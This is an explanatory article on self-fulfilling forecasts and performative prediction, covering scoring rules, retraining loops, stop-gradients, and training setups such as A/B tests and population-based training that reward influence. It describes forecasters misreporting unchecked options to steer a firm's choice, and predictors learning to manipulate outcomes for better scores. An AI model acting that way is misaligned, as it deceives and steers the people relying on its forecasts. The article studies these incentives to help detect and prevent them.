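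For yes/no events, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, with G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, under which the error is at most L_f/K. To keep it within one percentage point when the slope is 0.2, K has to be 20. But the stakes then become very uneven. With K = 20, the same misstatement is penalised 28 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half, and about 22,000 times as heavily at 75% as at 25%. A human expert would need to be paid millions in some cases and cents in others, and a model trained this way might estimate probabilities poorly wherever the stakes are low. Every rule that guarantees a small error has stakes that become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

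Such a rule also favours some accurate forecasts over others as strongly as before. G rises with p under the exponential rule, so with a large enough K the *Herald* would publish something close to 90%, and under the mirror image of the rule, something close to 10%. Whoever chose the scoring rule would therefore also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how likely a run on the bank was.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L_f. In a yes/no forecast, the forecaster can only raise or lower one probability, and a steep enough rule penalises every such change heavily. In a three-candidate race, it can also shift some probability from the second candidate to the third. This barely changes how predictable the race looks, but voters might react by making the first candidate more certain to win. The proof constructs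 such a response function for any proper scoring rule. The error it guarantees is only about 1.3% of L_f when influence is weak, so a fairly good rule could still exist.

Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to estimate typical errors rather than limits. With yes/no events, straight-line responses and the quadratic score, the worst error matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5, where it is 25 points. At steeper slopes it shrank, because the forecaster was already publishing 0% or 100% and the true probability followed the forecast more closely. For events with five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random response functions and dropped 52 because the computation took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average error was 0.10 and a quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138, measured as Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared errors over the five outcomes).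 They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in their toy setting.

The strength of the forecast's effect on the outcome correlated rather weakly with the error (0.31). The distance between the accurate forecast and an even spread over the five outcomes correlated somewhat more strongly (0.41). The balance condition implies roughly this pattern, since the error depends on both. Random functions give the forecaster a lot of influence. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fit to their results implies an average L_f of about 0.56, which is probably well above that of most real forecasters, so the simulated errors are more useful as a warning about influential forecasters than as an estimate for ordinary ones.

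### Errors that nobody can check

All the errors so far would show up in a long enough record. A forecaster that advises on a decision can sometimes keep its errors out of the record, because nobody tests its forecasts for the options the decision-maker rejects. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, restated here as a choice between two advertising campaigns. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. The firm asks for a forecast of each and runs the campaign with the higher forecast.

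An honest forecaster reports a 50% chance of success for the better campaign and 25% for the worse one. The firm runs the better campaign, and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better campaign and still reports 25% for the worse one, the firm runs the worse campaign and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. This halves the firm's chance of success, but the firm sees no sign that anything went wrong, because the forecast for the campaign it ran was exactly right and the only false forecast was for the campaign it never ran.

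The forecaster in this example can't change how well either campaign would do. It can only affect which one the firm picks, but that is enough to give it a reason to misreport. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on how people use the forecasts, no ordinary scoring rule reliably makes honesty the best strategy, except rules that give the same score whatever happens. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the same conflict of interest, in which an expert rewarded for accuracy gains by nudging a client towards more predictable actions. Hudson proposes competition between experts as a remedy.

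### Armstrong's perverse donor

In the campaign example, the firm suffers because a forecast was false. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that predictions that are accurate once everyone knows them can also be arbitrarily bad.

Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the size of the gift, and then writes a new cheque for one pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds a pound, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Both results are the same if the donor uses a penny instead of a pound. If the donor who subtracts a pound could also fine the charity, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine.

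None of these answers depends on the £1 million that the charity would have received if nobody had asked for a prediction. A predictor that maximises its accuracy costs the charity a million pounds to avoid an error of one pound. Accepting any prediction within a pound of the truth doesn't help much, because every figure in the range then passes and the original million gets no preference over the others.

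The example depends on the gift changing pound for pound with the prediction. The slope is then exactly one, and the gift stays £1 below the prediction until the prediction reaches the end of the range. If the donor moved only 90% of the way from £1 million towards the prediction before subtracting the pound, the only accurate prediction would be £999,990, and the charity would lose just £10. So a tiny quirk in the response can produce a disastrous fixed point only if people follow the prediction almost completely.

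Armstrong accepts that donors rarely behave like this, and that where predictions do confirm themselves, as in politics, the outcome was often close anyway. Armstrong worries more about predictions that make people try something new. The owner of a company with a steady profit of £100,000 a year asks a very capable AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction true. If the answer is £10 million, the owner may abandon everything except the one wild project that could conceivably earn that much. In these cases people react strongly because they trust the predictor to have seen something they haven't, so the slope is likely to be steepest for predictors with the best reputations.

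### Predictors trained on past data

One objection is that a predictor trained on past records would never find predictions like these, because its outputs can't change the records and so steering can't improve its score. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses such a predictor. (A stop-gradient tells a training program to treat some quantity as a constant.) The predictor may learn to model the world well and match its predictions to that model, without learning to choose predictions for their effects. If it later has to predict something it can influence, it can settle only on fixed points. It would give the film 70%, and it would have no preference for a prediction that makes the bank run certain.

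This answers the worry about steering but leaves Armstrong's worry largely unanswered. The charity still gets nothing, because the perverse donor's only fixed point is £0.

It is also uncertain whether training on past data would produce such a predictor. The same two researchers, writing elsewhere as Rubi and Johannes, point out that the past data contain no case in which the predictor's output affected the result. A predictor that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could therefore give identical answers throughout training, and nobody could tell from the scores which one had been produced. Rubi and Johannes thought that a predictor blind to all the effects of its predictions was unlikely to emerge by default, and they did not know how to make it more likely. Their argument and the objection both concern how a system might generalise, and neither is backed by an experiment.

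Armstrong grants that a simple sequence predictor, with no real understanding of the world, is unlikely to find a highly manipulative prediction by chance, but fears that it could reach one gradually. People adjust their behaviour a little even to ordinary predictions, and a predictor that keeps learning from the results will come to favour self-fulfilling predictions. This requires the predictor to keep learning after its release, from outcomes that its own predictions have affected.

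## How retraining can make forecasts self-fulfilling without any aim

Many deployed forecasting systems keep learning from outcomes that they have affected. When a model's accuracy slips, engineers usually assume that the world has changed, collect newer data and fit the model again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the tried and tested response to changes in data of every sort. If the model itself caused part of the change, the next model is fitted to outcomes that the last one influenced, without accounting for that influence. Repeated retraining can eventually produce a self-fulfilling forecast, although no step favours such forecasts.

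### Retraining as an algorithm

Perdomo and colleagues call this loop repeated risk minimisation. In the earlier notation, with θₜ for the model in use in round t, the next model is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

Retraining compares values of θ on fixed data, so the effects a candidate model would have once deployed cannot improve its score. If retraining returns the model already in use, that model is performatively stable.

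For a single probability forecast, this is the procedure that took the coin's forecast from 50% towards 80%. Each new forecast is the frequency that followed the last one, so with enough outcomes per round the algorithm becomes

pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ).

### Two starting points for the same bank

Suppose a newspaper predicts runs on many similar banks and updates its forecast in this way. Depositors respond as in the earlier example, with f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The table shows how the forecast changes from two starting values that are only two percentage points apart.

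| Retrainings | First forecast 59% | First forecast 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 89.4% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 89.9% |

Any first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above it leads to 90%. The influence slope explains why. Close to a fixed point, each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by the slope there. For this curve the slopes are

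- at 10%: 1 − 1.5(−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4
- at 60%: 1 − 1.5(0.5)(−0.3) = 1.225
- at 90%: 1 − 1.5(0.8)(0.3) = 0.64

So a small gap between the forecast and 10% shrinks by 60% each round, and a small gap to 90% shrinks by 36%, but a small gap to 60% grows by 22.5%. The 60% forecast is as accurate as the other two, and a newspaper that published exactly 60% would never have to change it. But after even a slight error, retraining would move the forecast further from 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in general, retraining that starts close enough to a fixed point will settle there if the slope at that point has an absolute value below one.

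Nothing in the process compares a 10% chance of a run with a 90% chance. Which one the forecast settles on depends on the first forecast, which might come from an older model or an editor's guess, and can also depend on luck. If the newspaper saw only 100 banks between updates, the frequency of runs after a 59% forecast would typically differ from the true 58.8% by about five points. The chance of a figure above 60% would be roughly one in three, and such a figure would start the forecast moving towards 90%.

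### Why weak influence guarantees convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion.

The first, ε, is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' settings are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, measured by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one pile into the other. The second, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves. Training follows that slope downhill, so a large β means that a small shift in the data can change the settings a lot. The third, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best settings, so the data tightly constrain those settings.

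By the theorem, if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the curvature is at least γ, the lowest point of the loss moves by at most βεd/γ. The two retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the originals. If this ratio is below one, every round brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

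For a single forecast under the quadratic penalty (p − y)², both β and γ equal 2, and ε is the steepest influence slope. The theorem's condition is then that the slope is below one everywhere, as already stated for the coin. The bank does not meet this condition.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In their example without curvature, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is β times θ times the outcome. The best fit is −1 when the outcome is positive and 1 when it is negative, so retraining jumps between the two extremes forever, however small ε is. The need for curvature limits where the theorem applies in practice. Simple models such as logistic regression have the required curvature if engineers add a penalty on large coefficients, but large neural networks generally don't.

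### Sudden responses and strong feedback

Retraining can also fail when people respond to a threshold. In the earlier epidemic example, a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast permits it. A forecast of 0% is followed by an outbreak, so the next forecast is 100%, which prevents one. The forecasts keep alternating between 0% and 100%, and each is as wrong as it could be.

Even continuous responses can make a stable model hard to find if they are strong. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that stable models still exist in this case but that finding one is PPAD-hard. Nobody knows a fast general method for PPAD-hard problems, such as computing an equilibrium of a game.

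One remedy is to retrain on the whole history of outcomes instead of only the latest ones. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a random choice among all the versions trained so far is then approximately stable, with no assumption about how people respond. In the epidemic example, the forecast becomes the share of all past periods with many cases. It falls whenever it is above 50% and rises otherwise, so it settles near 50%. This is hardly better than the coin-tossing forecaster described earlier, which was right only on average.

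Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, which increases their watch time. Suppose a video's average watch time is s + bh, where s depends only on the video, h is the platform's prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. Retraining converges if b is between −1 and 1, and the stable prediction is s/(1 − b). With invented numbers, if s is 2 minutes and b is 0.5, the stable prediction is 4 minutes. Visitors do then watch the video for an average of 4 minutes, but the prediction causes 2 of those minutes.

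If b is the same for every video, retraining inflates all the predictions in the same proportion, and the ranking still reflects the videos' merits. If b varies, the ranking can be wrong. A video that would earn 3 minutes on its own but has b = 0.1 gets a stable prediction of only 3.3 minutes. The platform ranks it below the 2-minute video, and the viewing figures match that ranking.

When b is 1 or more, predictions for such videos grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge again. The predictions are then too low, because with a penalty of strength δ, the actual watch time is 1 + δ times the prediction. Engineers could correct for this if they knew b. In Hardt's model, they can calculate it from three consecutive versions, because each change between versions is a fixed multiple of the one before. The calculation fails if visitors'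 tastes drift in the meantime.

### Stop-gradients

Engineers often adjust a model in small steps instead of refitting it from scratch. After each batch of outcomes, the training program calculates the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes with the model's settings, and moves the settings in the direction that lowers the penalty. When the forecast affects the outcome, there are two ways to calculate the gradient.

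Under the quadratic score, the full gradient is

2(p − f(p)) − (2p − 1)f′(p).

As before, the first term is the penalty for error and the second is the gain from influence. A *stop-gradient* treats f(p) as a constant, which removes the second term and leaves 2(p − f(p)). This expression is zero only when the forecast is accurate.

The first term is zero at the bank's 90% forecast, but the second is 0.8 × 0.64, or about 0.51. A program that uses the full gradient therefore raises the forecast to 100%, while one that uses a stop-gradient leaves it at 90%.

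Ordinary training on live outcomes has this effect by default. The program can't calculate how depositors would have reacted to a slightly different forecast. It only receives a 1 if a run happened or a 0 if it didn't, and training adjusts it toward forecasts that would have scored better on that result. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these adjustments on average exactly match those of the stop-gradient. If such training converges, it converges to a fixed point, though methods that compare the scores earned by different published forecasts can restore the missing term.

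They also describe the idea as a game. One player chooses a forecast p and scores well by matching a number q. The other chooses q and scores well by matching f(p). If the players choose at the same time, the first must take q as given, and the game's equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the first player moves first and the second responds, the first does better by anticipating the response, and the best choice is again the forecast with the highest expected score.

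Smaller retraining steps can also stabilize forecasts when the audience overreacts in the opposite direction. Suppose the wheat growers from the first example respond twice as strongly, so that f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, kept between 0 and 1. Full retraining from 52% gives 47.6%, 52.9% and 46.5%, and the swings grow until the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%. If the economist moves only halfway to the observed frequency each time, the forecasts are 49.8% and then 50.02%, and they settle at 50%. For the bank, smaller steps would slow the change in forecasts, but they would still settle at one of the same two values.

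### Stable models that perform badly

A stable model need not be optimal, as in the coin example, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it is within 2Lε/γ of a performatively optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. This seems to suggest that retraining usually produces a model close to the best one.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can end up at the worst model. In a version of the paper's example with numbers filled in, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it makes every data point z equal to 0.75θ, and the loss is 1 − θz + θ²/2. The model θ = 1 has a loss of 0.75. On the data this model produces, θ = 0.75 would have a loss of only 0.72, so retraining selects it. But deploying the new model changes the data, and its loss is then 0.86. The next retraining should reduce the loss to 0.84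 but instead raises it to 0.92.

Each new model looks like an improvement when engineers choose it but performs worse once they deploy it. Retraining converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 1, the highest of any model in the range. The convergence theorem applies because ε is 0.75, which is less than γ/β = 1. In this family of examples, retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β. The limit on the distance between the stable and optimal models also holds, but it doesn't rule out this outcome, because it allows a gap of 1.5 and the optimal models, 1 and −1, are only 1 away from the stable one.

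That loss function is artificial, but a similar thing can happen with an ordinary probability forecast. Perdomo (2025) considers an event whose true probability is one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Suppose the first forecast is 0%. The event happens 1% of the time, so the next forecast is 1%, the one after that is 2%, and after fifty retrainings the forecast reaches 50%. From then on it alternates between 50% and 51%. No forecast was wrong by more than a point, yet retraining raised the event's probability from 1% to about 50% and the expected penalty from 0.01 to about 0.25.

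Perdomo's own forecaster randomises, as in the epidemic example, between 50% and a very slightly higher number, so that its errors cancel. As the two numbers get closer together, the forecaster comes arbitrarily close to passing every accuracy test that doesn't jump between neighbouring forecasts. Its expected penalty is still about 25 times that of a forecaster who always publishes 0%. Someone who only compared the forecasts with the outcomes could easily conclude that the forecaster had no influence, because the outcomes look as they would if it had correctly described events it didn't affect.

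Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner should anticipate its own effects instead of retraining until the model stops changing, and Perdomo likewise argues that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. But they judge predictors by performative risk, and the forecast that minimises it for the bank is a 100% chance of a run. Their examples show that retraining can be a poor way to reduce error, but lower error need not benefit the people whose behaviour the model predicts.

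### When a sample fulfils forecasts and the population does not

In the cases so far, the people who supply the training data also respond to the finished model. But companies often try a model on a small group first. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model retrained on such a group will work for everyone else in *Performative Learning Theory*. One of their examples is a navigation app tested in San Francisco before its release across the Bay Area.

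In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Retraining then fits the model more closely to behaviour that the app has produced, and the test results look excellent. The error appears only after the wider release. Testing on more San Francisco drivers wouldn't reveal it, because they would also behave as predicted.

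Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much larger a model's error can be in the population than in the sample. The limits become looser as a larger share of the sample changes its behaviour in response to the forecasts. The researchers illustrate this with German employment records, imagining a job centre that uses forecasts of long-term unemployment to assign people to training courses. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one change in their records within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's error in the population would exceed its error in the sample by no more than 0.3 on the logarithmic score, on which always forecasting 50% incurs a penalty of 0.69. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3, and the 3% of people whose records changed account for the other 0.29.

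These figures describe a worst case, and the actual gap could be far smaller. The records also don't include any forecasts that a job centre used, so the calculation treats every recorded change as a response to a forecast. Even with these limits, the first model has the strongest guarantee, because engineers fitted it before anybody had responded to its forecasts. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend releasing that model, rather than retraining as usual, and using the later samples only to estimate how many people will respond to it.

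## Which training arrangements reward influence on outcomes

Retraining can make a forecast self-fulfilling without rewarding that effect, because engineers compare the candidate models on the same recorded outcomes. Other ways of building a forecaster also involve comparing rival forecasts or models. When all the rivals are scored on the same outcome, the most accurate one generally wins, but when each has its own audience and brings about its own outcome, one can win because its outcome was easier to predict.

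In the bank example from the earlier sections, a run is 90% likely if the newspaper publishes 90%, and 94.6% likely if it publishes 100%. Suppose the newspaper publishes each forecast for a separate group of similar banks. The expected penalty is 0.090 for the 90% forecast and 0.054 for the 100% forecast, so the 100% forecast scores better even though it is inaccurate. If the newspaper instead publishes only the 100% forecast and scores both on the same banks, the chance of a run is 94.6% for both. The expected penalties are then 0.0532 for the 90% forecast and 0.0540 for the 100% forecast, so the 90% forecast scores slightly better.

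A shared outcome doesn't remove the reward for influence entirely. In this example, publication moved the true probability 46% of the way from 90% to 100%. If publication had moved it more than halfway, the published forecast would have been closer to the true probability than its rival and would have won. But it couldn't have won just by making a run more certain, because both forecasts receive the same penalty for uncertainty.

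| Arrangement | Rivals | Outcomes | Can influence earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting to past data | Candidate settings of a model | The same records | No |
| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | Several forecasts for one question | The same known answer | No |
| Gradient updates from live published forecasts | The published forecast and slightly different ones | The same, because the program treats the outcome as a constant | No |
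| Trial and error with live published forecasts | Forecasts published in different cases | Different | Yes |
| A/B test between deployed versions | Versions with different users | Different | Yes |
| Human choice of the version with the best live record | Versions used at different times or places | Usually different | Yes |

Gradient updates and trial and error can both learn from live published forecasts, and they may look almost identical to the engineers who run them. Unlike a gradient update, trial and error varies the published forecasts at random and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each score includes any effect the forecast had on its readers, so on average the model moves towards forecasts that make outcomes predictable.

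### Language models trained on resolved questions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. These actions usually change the environment, so the program can learn to influence it. But most of the language-model forecasters described in 2025 and 2026 could not have learned to influence events from their forecasting rewards, because their developers used questions whose answers were already known.

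Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to read about an event and state a probability. The reward was the negative of the quadratic penalty, or Brier score. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FutureWorld* that the training questions were roughly 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. Market prices may have influenced some of those events, but the model's forecasts came too late to do so.

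*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 questions from the OpenForesight dataset and 2,000 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For open-ended questions, the reward combined the Brier score with a bonus for the right answer, because the Brier score alone gave the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. The bonus is harmless when the answer is fixed, but using the same reward on live published forecasts would increase the model's incentive to make its answers come true.

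Han and colleagues also describe a 120-billion-parameter model that Jeen, Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic trained on about 10,000 resolved yes/no questions. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that also learned from resolved questions. Its reward combined the Brier score with a penalty for badly formatted answers.

A common training method for these models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several forecasts for one question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a bank suffered a run and the model's forecasts were 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The penalties are 0.25, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, with an average of 0.115, so training favours the last two forecasts, though none of the four could have affected the bank.

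*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. A forecaster that can influence outcomes and maximises its expected score also exaggerates, so this drift could easily be mistaken for a sign of influence-seeking. But GRPO can cause the drift by itself. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model produces two forecasts, 69% and 71%. The higher forecast scores 0.012 better if the event happens and 0.028 worse if it doesn't. These differences cancel on average, but the standard form of GRPO divides them by their spread, so each win counts the same whatever its margin. The higher forecast wins 70% of the time, so training keeps pushing the forecast up. Overconfidence in a language model is therefore weak evidence that it seeks influence.

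*AlphaBet* proves that any model with the highest possible training reward is the best possible forecaster, provided that no information about the outcome leaks into the material the model reads. Such leakage passes from the outcome to the forecast, the opposite direction from influence. Training on resolved questions automatically rules out influence, but developers have to work to prevent leakage. Xu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that the text a language model was first trained on may already contain the answers.

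### Live questions

Answers to live questions, by contrast, cannot leak before the forecast is made, but the forecast might affect them. Han and colleagues built FutureWorld, which they present as the first open environment in which forecasting agents learn directly from the outcomes of their own predictions. At eight each evening, the system gives a model up to 500 questions about the next day. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. At half past eight the following evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates Brier rewards and updates the model by GRPO. It discards questions whose answers it cannot find in time, which on average were about 36% of the total. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

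FutureWorld gives little reward for influence, even though its questions are live. No step in the daily cycle requires anyone else to see the forecasts. Some questions are also about things no forecast could change, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will peak at 84–85°F. And if someone did publish one of the four forecasts for a question, all four would still be scored against the same outcome.

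UniPat AI's Echo also works with live questions, but Han and colleagues report that its rewards come from rubrics that grade the forecasting process. Echo is therefore not rewarded directly for outcomes.

| System | Training questions | Reward | Can influence earn credit in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | About 110,000 resolved events | Brier score | No |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | About 52,000 questions with known answers | Brier score, plus a bonus for right answers to open-ended questions | No |
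| Jeen, Aitchison and Mantic | About 10,000 resolved questions | Brier score | No |
| *AlphaBet* | Resolved questions | Brier score and format penalty | No |
| FutureWorld, by Han and colleagues | Up to 500 live questions a day | Brier score | Hardly, because rival forecasts share an outcome |
| UniPat AI's Echo | Live questions | Rubrics for the process | Not through outcomes |

A company could start rewarding influence on outcomes without changing its scoring rule. This would happen if it published one forecast per question and rewarded the model according to how that forecast turned out compared with forecasts on other questions. It would also happen if the company trained several versions of the model on resolved questions and kept the one that did best after release.

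### Choosing between deployed versions

An A/B test can reward influence quickly when the influence is strong. Suppose a firm publishes a 60% forecast for each bank in one group and a 90% forecast for each bank in another, and publication makes both forecasts exactly right. The 90% forecast then has an expected penalty 0.15 lower. With about 12 banks in each group, that gap would be twice its standard error.

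Weak influence takes far more data to detect. The film forecaster from the earlier example lowers its expected penalty by only 0.0027 when it exaggerates its forecast from 70% to 76.7%. A studio would need about 52,000 films for each version to detect that gap with the same confidence. No studio releases that many films, but a large online platform can make that many predictions.

An editor who keeps the forecaster with the best live record also selects on outcomes, perhaps without thinking of it as training. If each forecaster covers a different town, one whose readers have become predictable has an advantage. But when all the forecasters predict the same national election, none gains an advantage by making the race more predictable, because they share the outcome.

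Selection of this kind needs some variation to work on. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, expresses this for any trait that versions pass on unchanged when someone copies them:

change in the average trait = Cov(trait, relative success).

Relative success is the number of copies a version leaves, divided by the average number. Suppose two of ten forecasters are alarmist and leave two copies each, while the other eight leave one each. The alarmist share rises from 20% to 33%. If none of the ten were alarmist, the covariance between alarmism and relative success would be zero, and selection could not produce alarmist forecasters.

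*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to a small simulated model trained with GRPO. The researchers gave some actions a trait that never entered the reward but was correlated with the quality that did. That correlation changed the trait's frequency during training, but the frequency could not change if no action had the trait at the start. Similarly, alarmist forecasters may become more common because their alarms make outcomes predictable, or because they happen to be better informed. The equation gives the same increase in both cases, although only the first is sought influence.

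### What happened when Krueger and colleagues added selection

Real systems often nest one arrangement inside another. For example, engineers might train each model by ordinary gradient descent and then choose among the models by their live performance. Krueger and colleagues tested this combination with what they called the first published method for finding out whether a learning algorithm hides or reveals an incentive.

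In the supervised-learning test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. Predicting zero for both minimizes the immediate expected error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step, so it can be predicted perfectly. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the next step's error. A learner that did this at every step would have a lower average error if σ² were above 0.25.

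Plain gradient descent almost never learned to exploit the influence of predictions on outcomes. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error and treats the next step's data as fixed, but the benefit of influencing outcomes appears only in that data.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often did learn to predict more than 0.5. The error measure was the same as before, but a learner that had already made its environment predictable now scored better than the others, so the program copied it. Larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of selection made this more common.

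In a second test, a reinforcement learning agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward at the next step by a full point. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, which should make it defect every time. It almost always defected without the outer layer of selection, but it often cooperated under population-based training with large populations.

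Cooperation emerged even when agents were selected after every step, based only on that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because cooperation was correlated across steps. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the step before, and so is now collecting the benefit. A defector does well for one step, but if it defects again it scores half a point less than a steady cooperator. Similarly, a newspaper that compared its forecasters only on this month's results might favour one who had spent the previous year making readers predictable.

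The same correlation can mislead an algorithm with no outer layer. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This depended on an artificial starting point, including one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment more predictable, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run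 produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

It did not work in their simulated news recommender, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in similar articles, and users return more often if they like what they see. The researchers trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with or without selection every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

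Selection raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. Some drift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the environment. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. Those trained with selection caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity.

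Context swapping made little difference to the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to this environment because the copies of the audience diverge, and a recommender that has adapted to one is then moved to another. A company that rotated forecasting models between countries might have the same problem. The simulation is very crude, and its results held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests. It shows that selection can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often real recommenders exploit one.

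### Whether a capable predictor would seek influence anyway

The learners in these experiments benefited from influencing outcomes during training. Some AI safety researchers have worried that a very capable predictor might seek influence even if training never rewarded it.

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the researcher Abram Demski, a company builds a powerful prediction machine using something like gradient descent. An engineer in the story argues that the machine doesn't separate its answer from the event it predicts. The probability of the event given the answer is then the probability of an event given itself, which is always one, so the machine would assign probability one to any answer it settled on.

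John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine can't use its own answer as evidence while it is still working the answer out. Its model of the world might include an object called Predict-O-Matic, but it need not recognise that object as itself. Maxwell gave the example of a stock analyst who is about to publish an article saying a company is overvalued. The analyst realises that the article would make investors sell, and looks for one that would still be true after they had read it. Maxwell argued that a machine built only to find patterns in data would not take this extra step.

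The commenter evhub objected that training favours simple models. A predictor with a lot of information about itself would have to store its prediction methods twice, once for making predictions and once in its description of the world. Merging the two copies would be simpler, and would give the machine something like a self. Maxwell doubted this, because a system that can make predictions can't necessarily identify which object in the world it is. Neither had an experiment to settle the question.

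A predictor may not need to recognize itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Another commenter, Bunthut, imagined a predictor that is a metal box on a desk but doesn't know it. It believes only that the box makes self-fulfilling forecasts of a particular kind. When asked about something that depends on the box's next forecast, it works out which forecast would fit that description and gives it as its answer, which makes its belief true.

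Lukas Finnveden traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. Maxwell assumed a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, while Finnveden assumed a machine that makes live predictions and learns from what follows. Finnveden expected a method that "just tries things until something works" to find fixed points if its predictions affected the results. That method is the trial-and-error arrangement in the first table, so it would reward influence. But the results of Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it would usually end at the forecast with the best expected score, which is rarely a fixed point.

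Demski thought the line between seeking a self-fulfilling forecast and arriving at one was blurry. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and the predictions that work best as suggestions persist. The person and the machine together have searched for a fixed point, although the learning algorithm has not. If the machine starts to predict this process, it does part of the search itself.

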